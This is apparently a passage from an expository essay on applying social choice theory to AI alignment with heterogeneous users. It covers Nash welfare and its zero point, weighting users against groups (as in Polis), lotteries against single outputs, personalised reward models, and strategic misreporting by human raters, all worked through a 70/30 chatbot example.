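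Response times can indicate how strong preferences are without identifying anyone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. In the earlier example where a new reply was worth 1 to 70% of users and −10 to the rest, the 30% would reject it quickly, and their speed would indicate the strength of their preference, which their votes don't record. If all users have the same threshold, the method recovers the average difference in utility from one timed choice per anonymous person. However, a cautious person with a high threshold would look like someone with weak preferences, and standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

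Ge and colleagues estimate Nash welfare, but only when users' utilities lie in a known range above zero. They approximate the logarithm with a polynomial and calculate its average from the distribution of weights. If the highest utility is at most four times the lowest, a degree-three polynomial has an error below 0.01. If the ratio is 100, the error bound is about 1.2, so the estimate is least reliable when some users' utilities are close to zero, which is when Nash welfare matters most. Assuming that the range is above zero also serves the same purpose as C₀.

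Repeated questions, rankings, strong preferences and response times don't show where a user's utility is zero, because they all depend on differences between options. With enough of this data, a developer could know exactly how much better each user finds X than M and still not know whether the better mixture is 25% X or 100% X.

### Improving on the starting policy for everyone

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that avoids estimating utilities. It starts with an existing policy and users' rankings of its outputs, and moves probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first. No user's expected utility can then fall, whatever utilities underlie the rankings, so any welfare measure that never falls when a user gains can't fall either.

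They tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a target. Two simulated judges preferred short paths, but one also preferred paths that avoided certain areas. The table gives the improvement over the starting policy in standard deviations of the original reward.

| Training method | First judge | Second judge | Equal mixture of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
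| Self-play on preferences | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only the new method helped both judges, though its overall gain was smaller than self-play's. But the two judges agree about path length, which leaves plenty of room for changes that help both. In the 70/30 example, the two groups rank the options in opposite orders, so every change would hurt one of them. The method would therefore leave a policy unchanged if it always chose X, or if it always chose Y. The method does not need a zero point for utility, but the starting policy affects its result even more than a zero point would, because every user can veto a departure from that policy.

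### Sen's objection

The Nash product most often sets zero utility at the status quo and measures each person's gain from there. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen objected to using the result as a standard of fairness. Unemployed workers may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a job. Nash's solution might predict this bargain, but the workers get so little because they are desperate, and their desperation doesn't make the bargain just.

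The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose an existing model gives each majority user 0.5 and each minority user 0. If the developer measures gains from those levels, the best mixture is 62.5% X and 37.5% M, which gives majority users 0.85 and minority users 0.225. Because the old model served minority users badly, they get half of the 0.45 they would get if everyone's zero were at 0 on the original scale.

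One reply is that people are entitled to their starting points. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* suggest that when people had very different levels of utility before a decision, it may make more sense to look at what each gains or loses than at where each ends up. This is persuasive when people can decline to take part, as contributors to a voluntary fund can, but less so when an earlier decision by the same developer created the difference in utility.

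Nakamura and Kaneko measure utility from an outcome that is among the worst for everybody instead of from the status quo, which removes the advantage of a good starting position. But if that outcome is a disaster, all the available replies are far above it and c is large. In the 70/30 example, the product rule then gives X all the time, and the minority loses the protection that made the rule attractive. A defender could accept this and say that an unwelcome reply about grief is a small matter compared with a disaster. Someone who cares about fair shares in this decision would want a zero much closer to the options.

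A shared constant like C₀ also doesn't depend on the status quo. It gives every party the same utility when the weighted sum of features is 0, which amounts to comparing utility levels between people. Nash welfare was meant to make such comparisons unnecessary.

### What would settle it

Part of the disagreement is about which outcome should count as zero, and better measurement can't resolve that. For a chatbot, the candidates include getting no reply, keeping the existing model, and getting the reply the user likes least. Each implies a different view of what users are entitled to before the developer chooses.

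Once people agree on which outcome has zero utility, its distance from the options is a matter of fact. The developer could add "no reply" to the comparisons, but if almost any reply is better than none, users would pick the reply nearly every time and the data would show little about how much better it is. At β = 10, a user would choose "no reply" over a reply that is better by 1.8 about once in 66 million comparisons.

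Choices between gambles would work better. The developer can offer each user either M for certain or a gamble that gives their favourite reply with probability p and no reply otherwise, and find the p at which the user is indifferent. That probability equals the utility of M divided by the utility of the favourite, with both utilities measured relative to no reply. Philosophers have also studied *extensive measurement*, the method behind scales such as length, on which one rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the other laid end to end. Nebel examines what follows for social choice if welfare can be measured this way. Unlike gambles, this method would need a way to combine two chatbot replies, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

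In the 70/30 example, p is 60% if c = 0, 80% if c = 1 and 86% if c = 1.8. These answers are far enough apart for a survey to distinguish, though no number of comparisons between X, M and Y could. If users' answers are near 60%, the choice between the product and the average matters a great deal to the minority. If they are above 86%, both rules choose X.

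## Whether to count users or groups

Besides agreeing on where each user's utility is zero, people using the product rule must decide whose utilities to multiply. Per-user Nash welfare has one factor for each person. *Per-group Nash welfare* has one factor for each group, usually the average utility of its members, so every group counts once whatever its size. Supporters of counting users want a group's influence to grow with its membership, while those who prefer counting groups want each community to have an equal say.

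In the 70/30 example, each majority user has utility u and each minority user has utility v. Maximizing the per-user product, u^70 × v^30, selects X 25% of the time and M 75% of the time, which gives majority users 0.7 and minority users 0.45. Maximizing the per-group product, u × v, always selects M, which gives everyone 0.6.

The per-group answer also depends on how the developer labels people. Suppose the religious reply Y suits followers of three religions equally well, and the developer records each religion as a separate group of ten. The per-group product becomes u × v^3. Three of the four groups now want Y, so the rule selects M 62.5% of the time and Y 37.5%. Majority users' utility falls to 0.375 and minority users' utility rises to 0.75, although nobody's preferences have changed. The majority would likewise gain if the developer split it into several groups.

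| What the product counts | Majority's share of the factors | Best mixture | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users | 70% | 25% X, 75% M | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Two groups | 50% | 100% M | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four groups, three of them in the minority | 25% | 62.5% M, 37.5% Y | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Five groups, four of them in the majority | 80% | 50% X, 50% M | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Dividing 30 users who all have utility v into three labeled groups of 10 doesn't change the per-user product, because v^10 × v^10 × v^10 is still v^30. It doesn't change the result of the worst-off rule here either, because identical copies of a group leave the minimum the same, a property called clone invariance.

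### Equal persons or equal communities

With two groups, the per-group product gives each minority user about 2.3 times (70/30) the influence of each majority user. Supporters of counting users object that a preference shouldn't gain weight just because few people share it. They can add that most people belong to many groups, so the per-group result depends on which grouping the developer chooses. A retired Catholic nurse, for example, could be grouped by age, religion or profession. Minority users also still get 0.45 each in the example under per-user counting, so their preferences aren't ignored.

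The case for counting groups is strongest when the decision is between communities. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One of its two methods was to look for statements with agreement above a threshold in every one of a set of demographic groups. A statement that only one side accepts isn't common ground, even if that side has three times as many participants. *Groups and consensus*, Chorus Labs' guide to another tool for public discussion, gives a more general reason for weighting groups equally: "smaller groups also have their voice heard".

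Someone who holds this view may not regard the result with three religions as a mistake. If each religious community has its own claim to be heard, it would be wrong to record the three as one group. But average utility falls to 0.49, compared with 0.60 when M plays all the time, and the 70 secular users get half as much as the other 30. The developer also needs a reason to treat those 70 users as a single community.

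### How Polis multiplies agreement across groups

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, uses a per-group product. Participants vote on short statements, many of which other participants wrote, and the software sorts the voters into opinion groups. It then scores each statement. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the non-profit behind Polis, the score is the product over all groups of

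(number in the group who agree + 1) / (number in the group who voted + 2).

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a value of 1/2 and keep the product above 0 when a whole group disagrees. Apart from this small adjustment, a group's size doesn't affect the score. The Computational Democracy Project presents the score as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority", and notes that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

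The next table gives scores for two statements on which all 100 users vote. The last column splits the minority into three equal groups that vote alike.

| Statement | Majority who agree | Minority who agree | Score with two groups | Score with four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Second | 42 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The first statement wins when users are divided into two groups and the second wins when they are divided into four, even though the votes don't change and the first has 78 supporters to the second's 63.

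Even with the groups fixed, the product favours small groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that 60 of 100 people approve, when the groups have 70 and 30 members. If both groups approved at a rate of 60%, there would be 42 approvals from the majority and 18 from the minority, and the product would be 0.36. But the product is highest, at about 0.43, with 30 approvals from each group, which is everyone in the minority and fewer than half of the majority. This is because one more approval raises the product by a larger percentage when it comes from the group with fewer approvals so far. If each group's approval rate were raised to a power proportional to the group's size, as in a per-user product, equal rates would score highest. Equal rates also score highest under the minimum approval rate across groups, which another platform,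 Remesh, uses.

These scores depend on how well the software groups participants. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the software sorts participants into two to five groups. It updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on the order of events. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations and was usually higher in the rest. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. But each additional group adds a factor to the product, so an arbitrary feature of the software can change which statements count as common ground.

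This went badly wrong when Blair and colleagues applied their own version of Polis's method to approval ballots from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election. Although 47% of these voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, the method ranked him 11th out of 12 candidates because of how it had grouped the voters.

Blair and colleagues propose replacing the single grouping with many. Every statement splits people into those who approve it and those who don't, so they score how well a statement bridges each of these splits and take the average. One version, *pairwise disagreement*, scores a statement by adding, for every pair of people who approve it, the fraction of all statements on which the two voted differently. This rewards support from people who usually disagree, without assigning anyone to a permanent group, and it ranked Bayrou first. The labelling problem partly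 remains, because if participants submit ten statements about the same quarrel, people who differ on that quarrel will look much further apart. Blair and colleagues accept that their approach relies on the statements being a reasonable guide to how opinion divides, and they suggest giving less weight to irrelevant ones.

### Groups in AI training

*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts social groups equally for a different purpose. It aims to let the style of an answer vary between groups but not its correctness. Chatbots that adapt to their users can give some of them less accurate answers. In one test it cites, a model answered factual questions with 62% accuracy when it took on the persona of an Obama supporter and 54% when it took on that of a Trump supporter.

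The method defines 75 groups by attributes such as gender, age and education. For each training question, it samples eight groups and has the model answer on behalf of a member of each. The model then receives the differences between its answers and revises them over up to four rounds. An answer gains reward for being correct and for suiting the user's preferences, and loses reward if its correctness departs from the average across the groups. For each sampled group, the training objective adds the group's total reward R and a Nash-inspired term, a multiple of log(R + ε), where ε is a small constant. Each sampled group counts once, regardless of how many people belong to it.

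Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this term by removing it. On StereoSet, a test of social bias, accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, and average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 70.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 80.0% to 71.3%, about the same as before any training. These are averages of two runs on one small model, but the drops are large.

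Equal weights are easy to defend here because a correct answer for one group takes nothing from another, and a group's size is no reason to give its members less accurate answers. The 70/30 example is harder because the groups want different things and must share the result. Labels can still matter in TriAlign, because if a developer samples all labels equally often, an attribute with ten categories will appear five times as often as one with two.

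Some methods presented as counting users count groups in practice. Ahmed and Ghasemi's formula has one equally weighted factor for each user, but in their sushi experiment each "user" is a cluster of people. This gives members of small clusters more influence. It can also hide people the rule was meant to protect. If eight members of a cluster have utility 1 and two have 0, the cluster contributes a factor of 0.8, whereas a true per-user product would be 0. Anyone comparing such methods therefore has to check what the researchers entered as a user.

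### A separate guarantee for every group

A developer can avoid weighing groups against each other if different users can receive different replies. In the 70/30 example, if each user's group is known, the chatbot can give X to the majority and Y to the minority, and everyone gets 1.

This is harder when groups overlap, because a user who belongs to several groups still receives only one reply. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives a method in which the developer names the groups in advance and each group has its own mixture of replies. A user receives a weighted blend of their groups' mixtures. Whenever a user compares two replies, the method updates the mixtures and weights of that user's groups. With enough data, no fixed mixture can beat the resulting policy by much in comparisons averaged over any named group.

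Under the Bradley–Terry model, this limits distortion for every group at once. Each group's distortion is measured against the average utility its members would get from the best single mixture for that group. The limit is the same as the best one possible for the whole population.

Splitting the minority into three groups does little harm under this approach, because each new group gets its own guarantee without reducing the majority's influence. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%. The guarantee covers only the average for each group on the developer's list, so it doesn't protect an unlisted minority or every member of a listed group.

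The paper tests its method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which serves everyone the same mixture. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so training on the whole population left the worst-served group worse off than no training would have.

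None of this helps when everyone has to share one outcome, as with office music, a city park or a model's single default reply. This also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues point out that this information is often unavailable, so their population-proportional method infers the possible group sizes from comparisons.

### When the sample is biased

Per-user Nash welfare doesn't use labels, but it doesn't correct for who took part. Suppose 30% of the population wants the religious reply, but only 10 of the 100 people in the sample do. The rule then chooses X 75% of the time and M 25% of the time. Majority users get 0.9 and minority users get 0.15, a third of the 0.45 they would get with a representative sample.

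Reweighting can fix this if the developer knows the true shares. Each minority user in the sample gets a weight of 30/10 = 3, and each majority user gets 70/90 ≈ 0.78. Multiplying the logarithm of each user's utility by that weight restores the mixture of 25% X and 75% M. This correction uses group labels, but splitting a group doesn't distort it. If the developer records three religions, each with 10% of the population, their combined weight is still 30%.

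Giving the two groups equal weight would also help the minority, but it would overcorrect by choosing M all the time. It is the right correction only if the groups are about the same size in the population. In this example, M is the per-user answer whenever the majority group makes up 60% or less of the population.

Reweighting assumes that the ten minority users who answered resemble those who didn't, and it triples the effect of any mistake in their answers. It also requires population figures. A developer may find official figures for age or religion, but probably not for how many people want a religious reply to a message about grief. Because many demographic groups are underrepresented online, Nguyen and colleagues instead had a language model write additional personas for them, though they acknowledge that invented personas may carry stereotypes and miss real differences.

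Even the number of users can be uncertain. Polis usually identifies participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can be counted more than once. Gelauff also notes that the organisers effectively decide who hears about a conversation. A count of participants may therefore reflect whom the organisers contacted more than it reflects the public.

### Who has the claim

Better data can settle part of this dispute. If only individuals have a claim to influence, equal weights for groups are at most a rough correction for a biased sample, and accurate population figures would make them unnecessary. But someone who thinks communities have claims of their own could accept those figures and still favor equal weights. On that view, the sample only has to be large enough to show what each community wants, and the difficult part is deciding which communities to count.

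A developer who counts groups should settle the list of groups, and the reasons for it, before seeing which group labels favour which reply. Religious communities that must live under a shared policy have a plausible claim to be on the list. Clusters that an algorithm found in a set of votes have a much weaker claim, because the algorithm could just as easily have produced a different number of them.

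## Whether to choose one output or a mixture

Per-user Nash welfare guarantees each group its fair share only when the decision can be a mixture, because the proof moves a small part of the mixture from one option to another. A town with one fountain to place can't divide it between sites. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) gives the simplest case, in which there are two people and two possible outcomes, each worth something to only one of them. Either choice leaves one person with nothing, so no rule that must pick one outcome can guarantee both people any positive fraction of their share. A coin toss gives each person, in expectation, half the value of their preferred outcome. Whether that counts as a fair share depends on whether fairness is about people's chances or about what they end up with.

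### One user's veto

If mixtures are allowed in the 70/30 example, maximizing Nash welfare selects X 25% of the time and M 75% of the time. If only a single option is allowed, it selects M, as the worst-off rule does, because X and Y each leave somebody with 0, which makes the product 0.

M is a decent compromise there, but the same reasoning can give a terrible result. Suppose 99 users get 1 from X and 0.1 from M, while one user gets 0 from X and 0.1 from M. The product is 0 for X and 0.1^100 for M, which is tiny but positive. Nash welfare therefore picks M if it is limited to single options, and all 100 users get only 0.1.

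If the rule can play X for a share x of the time and M for the rest, the sum of logarithms is

99 ln(0.1 + 0.9x) + ln(0.1 − 0.1x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 89/90, or about 98.9%.

| Decision | Each of the 99 | The one user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| M always (Nash, single options) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 98.9% X, 1.1% M (Nash, mixtures) | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.98 |

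The one user now gets slightly more than the 0.001 they would get from choosing the output 1% of the time, and the other 99 get almost everything they want. The preferences and the formula haven't changed, so the veto comes from forbidding mixtures.

The veto also requires a utility of exactly 0. If X were worth more than 10^−100 to the one user, X would have the higher product and win. No survey could detect that difference, so a developer shouldn't let a decision depend on it. The choice of M in the 70/30 example is much less sensitive to small differences, since X would win only if it were worth more than about 0.18 to each minority user.

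Fain and colleagues show that single-option Nash welfare can also fail large groups. In a version of their example, a council has to answer yes or no on ten issues. Ten residents each care about a different issue and get a utility of 1 from a yes on it. Ten others get 1 from every no and 0.1 from every yes. Any no would leave somebody with 0, so the council maximizes Nash welfare by answering yes on all ten issues. All 20 residents then get 1, although the second ten, half the town, could have had 10 each. If the council could mix its answers, it would maximize Nash welfare by answering yes five ninths of the time on every issue, which gives the first ten residents 0.56 each and the second ten 5 each.

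To fix this, Fain and colleagues add a constant to each user's utility before taking logarithms. They scale utilities so that the most any user can get from one issue is 1. With a constant of 1, the rule chooses "no" ten times, and the first ten residents get nothing. Fain and colleagues consider this arguably fairer, because those ten can't agree on what they want. They prove that under this rule, no group's proportional share would have given every member two units more. That guarantee is useful over a long list of issues, but it rules nothing out for a single issue, where nobody can get more than one unit.

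Adding the constant also changes the zero point. A large enough constant switches the choice from M to X in the 70/30 example, while 0.1 is more than enough to end the one-user veto.

### Before the draw and after it

A lottery can be fair before the draw and still produce a very unequal result. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to place a shared facility, distinguishes two versions of the worst-off rule. The ex-ante version uses the expected outcome of the person for whom it is worst. The ex-post version takes the worst-off person's outcome in each possible result and averages these outcomes. The next table applies both versions to the 70/30 example and does the same for Nash welfare, given as a geometric mean.

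| Decision | Lowest utility, before | Lowest utility, after | Nash, before | Nash, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M always | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% X, 30% Y | 0.30 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 25% X, 75% M | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

If a mixture is scored by the outcomes after the draw, its score is the weighted average of its options' scores, so it can never beat the best single option. Both rules then choose M. Nash welfare can favor a mixture only if the evaluation counts people's chances before the draw, or if the shares are real divisions of time or money.

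Average utility avoids this choice because it has the same value before and after the draw. Conversely, Myerson (1981) proved in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that an efficient rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition, which roughly requires that the timing make no difference. Under a weaker timing condition and Nash's independence condition, an efficient rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Nash welfare is efficient and satisfies independence but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must fail even the weaker timing condition.

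The order of the calculation also matters when a system learns by trial and error. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) studies an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward. The geometric mean is taken over rounds, not users. Earlier work calculated the expected reward in each round, then took the geometric mean of those expected rewards. Ghosh instead takes the geometric mean of the rewards in each complete run, then averages over runs.

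Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. An algorithm picks between them at random in the first of 100 rounds and chooses correctly from then on. Its expected reward is 0.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, so the first method gives 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.993. The second method gives 0.5, because half of all runs include a reward of 0 and therefore have a geometric mean of 0. For this reason, Ghosh has to assume that every option has an average reward above 0.

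Ghosh gives a clinical trial as an example of a case that calls for the second method. Each group of patients goes through one irreversible sequence of treatments, so a good average over runs that never happened doesn't help them. The same concern applies to a minority that has one chance in a lottery and loses.

Philosophers and economists disagree about which perspective is right. Diamond's coin-toss objection to Harsanyi supports looking at chances. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) defends looking at results. One of its criteria replaces each possible result with the utility level that would be equally good if everybody had it, then takes the expected value. If Nash welfare ranks the results, that level is the geometric mean of people's utilities, so this criterion gives the last column of the table.

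Ordinary people seem to use both perspectives, one after the other. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) describes a prize draw with ten red and ten blue tickets. Household A already holds all the red ones, and a participant decides who gets the blue ones. Most people give them all to household B, which makes the chances equal. When they learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally between A and B. Anyone who makes both choices gives A a 75% chance of winning from the start, because A wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue.

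Andreoni and colleagues then tested whether people regard this as a mistake. About 40% of participants strictly preferred to commit to their first decision, and about 30% preferred to stay free to change it. But the people most likely to switch were also more likely than others to want that freedom, and many planned the switch in advance. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to treat people equally at whatever point one has to decide. A town that settles a dispute by lottery should therefore expect demands to reopen the dispute, even from people who had called the lottery fair.

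### One draw or many

The conflict between chances and results shrinks when a decision is repeated. If the office picks its music at random each day, with a 25% chance of X and a 75% chance of M, there is about a 95% chance that M will play on 67 to 83 of the next 100 days. A fixed rota of one day of X and three of M gives the same proportions without any randomness.

Aziz and colleagues limit their case for mixtures to frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as those about club meetings and television schedules. For rare, high-stakes decisions, they describe a single outcome as the ideal and a lottery as second best, useful for breaking ties or when there is no Condorcet winner. This seems right, because someone who loses a draw over the site of the only hospital can't expect a better result soon, as they could with a draw over each day's music.

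A chatbot falls between these cases. It may answer millions of messages about grief, but a particular user may send only one. Under the Nash mixture, one minority user in four would get X, with a utility of 0, and the others would get M. The minority as a whole gets its share, but a user who sends only one message and gets X has no later response to make up for it.

When voters elect a committee, a lottery can be fair both before and after the draw. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) uses the method of equal shares to construct a lottery over committees that gives every group a fair share before the draw. Every committee it can draw also satisfies extended justified representation, so sufficiently large groups with shared favourites are represented whichever committee is drawn. This works because a committee has several seats to distribute. With a single seat, the guarantee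 after the draw covers only a group that includes all the voters.

Lotteries are harder to design for city budgets, according to *Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting* (2024). A budget of $3 million would pay for one and a half projects that cost $2 million each. A lottery can match that on average only by sometimes building two, which costs $4 million. The paper therefore allows limited departures from the budget. But when voters can like projects to different degrees, its weakest fairness guarantee before the draw still conflicts with its weakest guarantee after the draw, even if all projects cost the same.

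### Writing one consensus statement

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) uses a different rule for each kind of output. Its system writes statements on behalf of people with conflicting opinions. A language model prompted with one person's opinion stands in for that person, and the person's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it. A statement that the model would never write therefore has zero utility.

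To build a lottery over statements, the system lists the possible statements, finds the probabilities that maximise Nash welfare, and converts these into probabilities for each next word or part of a word. A language model that samples from them produces each complete statement with its intended probability. The lottery satisfies core fair share, which means no group would do better by using its share of the decision separately.

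Blair and Larson tested this on an artificial problem with 81 possible statements by searching for the group that could gain most by breaking away. No group could gain under the Nash lottery, however polarised the simulated people were. As polarisation rose, it became very easy for some group to do better than under a system that always wrote the statement with the highest total utility. Real statements are much longer, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with length, so the system can consider only some of them and the guarantee covers only those. Discarding the wrong statements can reduce Nash welfare by an unlimited factor.

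For a single statement, Blair and Larson switch to the worst-off rule because they think a consensus statement should be acceptable to everyone. Their best method, beam search, keeps the four most promising unfinished drafts at each step. They scored each finished statement by its *perplexity* under the least satisfied person's model. Lower perplexity is better, because it means the model assigns higher probability to the statement's words.

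| Method | Perplexity for the least satisfied person |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four steps ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, same language model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine is an earlier system that drafts statements, collects critiques and puts the drafts to a vote. Beam search had an advantage in the comparison because it was guided by the same measure used to score the results. The original Habermas Machine also used a different language model, whose wording may have been less natural for the scoring model. The experiment covered three issues, and no people rated the new statements. In a separate test on 42 people's views about abortion, the models' scores for statements correlated only fairly weakly with the people's ratings.

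So the results show that the search works, but they don't yet show that the least satisfied person would like the statement it finds. Blair and Larson also have no fairness guarantee for the single statement. They recommend treating it as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

### Several replies, or one for each user

A developer may not need to impose a shared reply. If the chatbot shows both X and Y, users can choose for themselves, and the developer doesn't have to know which group anyone belongs to.

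*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that the best win rate any method can guarantee with k replies is k/(k + 1). A user who finds all replies equally good and picks one at random will choose a rival reply over the k others one time in k + 1.

To reach this rate, the developer trains one policy in a game with k + 1 players. Each player produces a reply, and a player wins if the user prefers their reply to all the others. Duplicates don't win, so copying a popular reply is a poor strategy and the policy stays varied. For two replies in the 70/30 example, the equilibrium policy produces X 54% of the time, Y 30% and M 16%. When users pick the better of two independent draws, the majority averages 0.86 and the minority 0.63. Both figures are higher than the Nash mixture's 0.70 and 0.45, but they are below 1 because the two draws are often the same or leave out a user's favourite. A policy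 that chose its two replies jointly could always show X and Y, but such policies are harder to train.

The guarantee protects only fairly large minorities. With two replies it requires a rate of two thirds, and X alone already achieves 70%, so a system could meet it by showing X twice. With three replies the requirement is 75%, which the system can't meet unless Y sometimes appears. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't prove in general that training will find the equilibrium with more than two players. Reading several replies also takes effort, so the paper suggests that a second model could choose for the user, based on information about them.

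That would be personalisation, which tends to work worst for people with unusual preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that take a user's identity or past choices into account. In the Personal-LLM dataset, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support from others. In the DSP dataset, it was three preference types, each with 5% of users. The table shows how often each model predicted a user's choice between two replies.

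| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Although VPL and GPO are personalised, they predicted the minority's choices on Personal-LLM less accurately than the ordinary model did. Zhao and colleagues explain that common preferences still dominate training because the examples of them are more numerous and more consistent.

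PAFO, their own method, first trains a model on everybody and then makes a specialised copy for each minority group. A single final model then learns to reproduce the judgement of whichever specialist fits each training example. PAFO needs group labels only during training. The final step matters because specialising for one group can reduce accuracy for another. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist reached 86.7% accuracy for that group, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5%. PAFO improved on P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets, though on Personal-LLM the minority still trailed the majority by 16 percentage points.

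Personalisation can be better than a shared mixture even if it sometimes picks the wrong reply. For a rough estimate, suppose a system chooses between X and Y for each user in the 70/30 example and is right as often as PAFO or GPO was on Personal-LLM. At PAFO's accuracy, minority users would get 0.75 and majority users 0.91, and both groups would do better than under the shared Nash mixture. At GPO's accuracy, minority users would get 0.34, less than the 0.45 they get from the mixture. A developer should therefore check accuracy for users with rare preferences before replacing a shared reply with a personalised one.

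Some decisions, such as a city budget or a model's default reply, stay collective however good personalisation becomes. A joint statement also loses its purpose if every signatory gets a different version. And when a reply affects others, as with a request for help in deceiving someone, their preferences count as well as the user's. Offering more replies doesn't give those people a say, so the developer still needs a shared rule about which replies the system may offer.

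## Whether people gain by misreporting

The rules so far assume we know people's true preferences, but a town or an AI developer has only the preferences people report. If people can gain by misreporting, a rule that is fair when applied to true preferences may be unfair when applied to reported ones.

In the 70/30 example, per-user Nash welfare chooses X 25% of the time and M 75%, which gives each majority user a utility of 0.7 and each minority user 0.45. If one majority user claims to get nothing from M, when it is worth 0.6 to them, X's share rises to about 29%. That user's true utility rises to 0.715, and each minority user's falls to 0.43.

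If all 70 majority users report that M is worth 0.5, they get 0.76 each and the minority gets 0.36. If all 70 report that it is worth 0, the rule drops M and chooses X 70% of the time and Y 30%. This puts majority users back at 0.7 and minority users down at 0.3, so the misreport hurts the minority without helping anyone. Anyone who checked these outcomes against the reports would find that each group got its fair share.

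### Strategyproofness and exclusion

A rule is *strategyproof* if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Aziz and colleagues study this for mixtures when each user gets 1 from options they like and 0 from the rest. A user can then misreport only by hiding an option they like or by claiming to like one they don't.

The average rule is strategyproof in this setting because it picks the option with the most approvals. A person who misreports either withholds approval from an option they like or approves one they dislike, which can only make the liked option more likely to lose or the disliked one more likely to win.

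The worst-off rule (leximin) is not strategyproof, as a three-person example from Aziz and colleagues shows. Suppose a club is choosing days for its meetings. Eva can attend on Mondays or Tuesdays, Finn only on Tuesdays, and Gia only on Thursdays. Leximin holds half the meetings on Tuesdays and half on Thursdays, so everyone can attend half of them. If Eva hides that she is free on Tuesdays, leximin gives each of the three days a third of the meetings. Eva can then attend two thirds of them, while Finn and Gia drop to one third.

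The club can prevent this by turning people away on days they said they couldn't attend. Eva would then get only the Monday meetings, a third of the total, so she would have done better to tell the truth. A rule is *excludable strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting when the organiser excludes people from options they claim to dislike. Aziz and colleagues prove that leximin meets this weaker standard.

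Clubs can exclude people from meetings and cable companies can exclude them from channels, but a broadcaster can't exclude anyone who has an aerial. To exclude annotators, an AI developer would have to withhold certain replies from those who had rated them poorly, which is impractical if the annotators are anonymous contractors using the same public model as everyone else.

### The impossibility theorem

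Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005), in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, proved that no rule for such mixtures can be efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing each of n users their individual fair share of 1/n. The theorem applies to rules that treat all users alike and all options alike, when there are at least five users and 17 options. They conjectured that even guaranteeing every user more than zero would be impossible.

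Brandl and colleagues proved this conjecture in 2021. Their argument for five users and four options is short, and it works with the radio stations from earlier:

| Listener | Really likes |
|---|---|
| 1 | pop |
| 2 | pop, jazz |
| 3 | pop, news |
| 4 | rock, jazz |
| 5 | pop, rock |

Swapping rock and jazz, along with listeners 2 and 5, leaves the table unchanged, so the rule must give rock and jazz equal time. That time must be more than zero, or listener 4 would get nothing. Since jazz plays some of the time, listener 5 gets less than 1.

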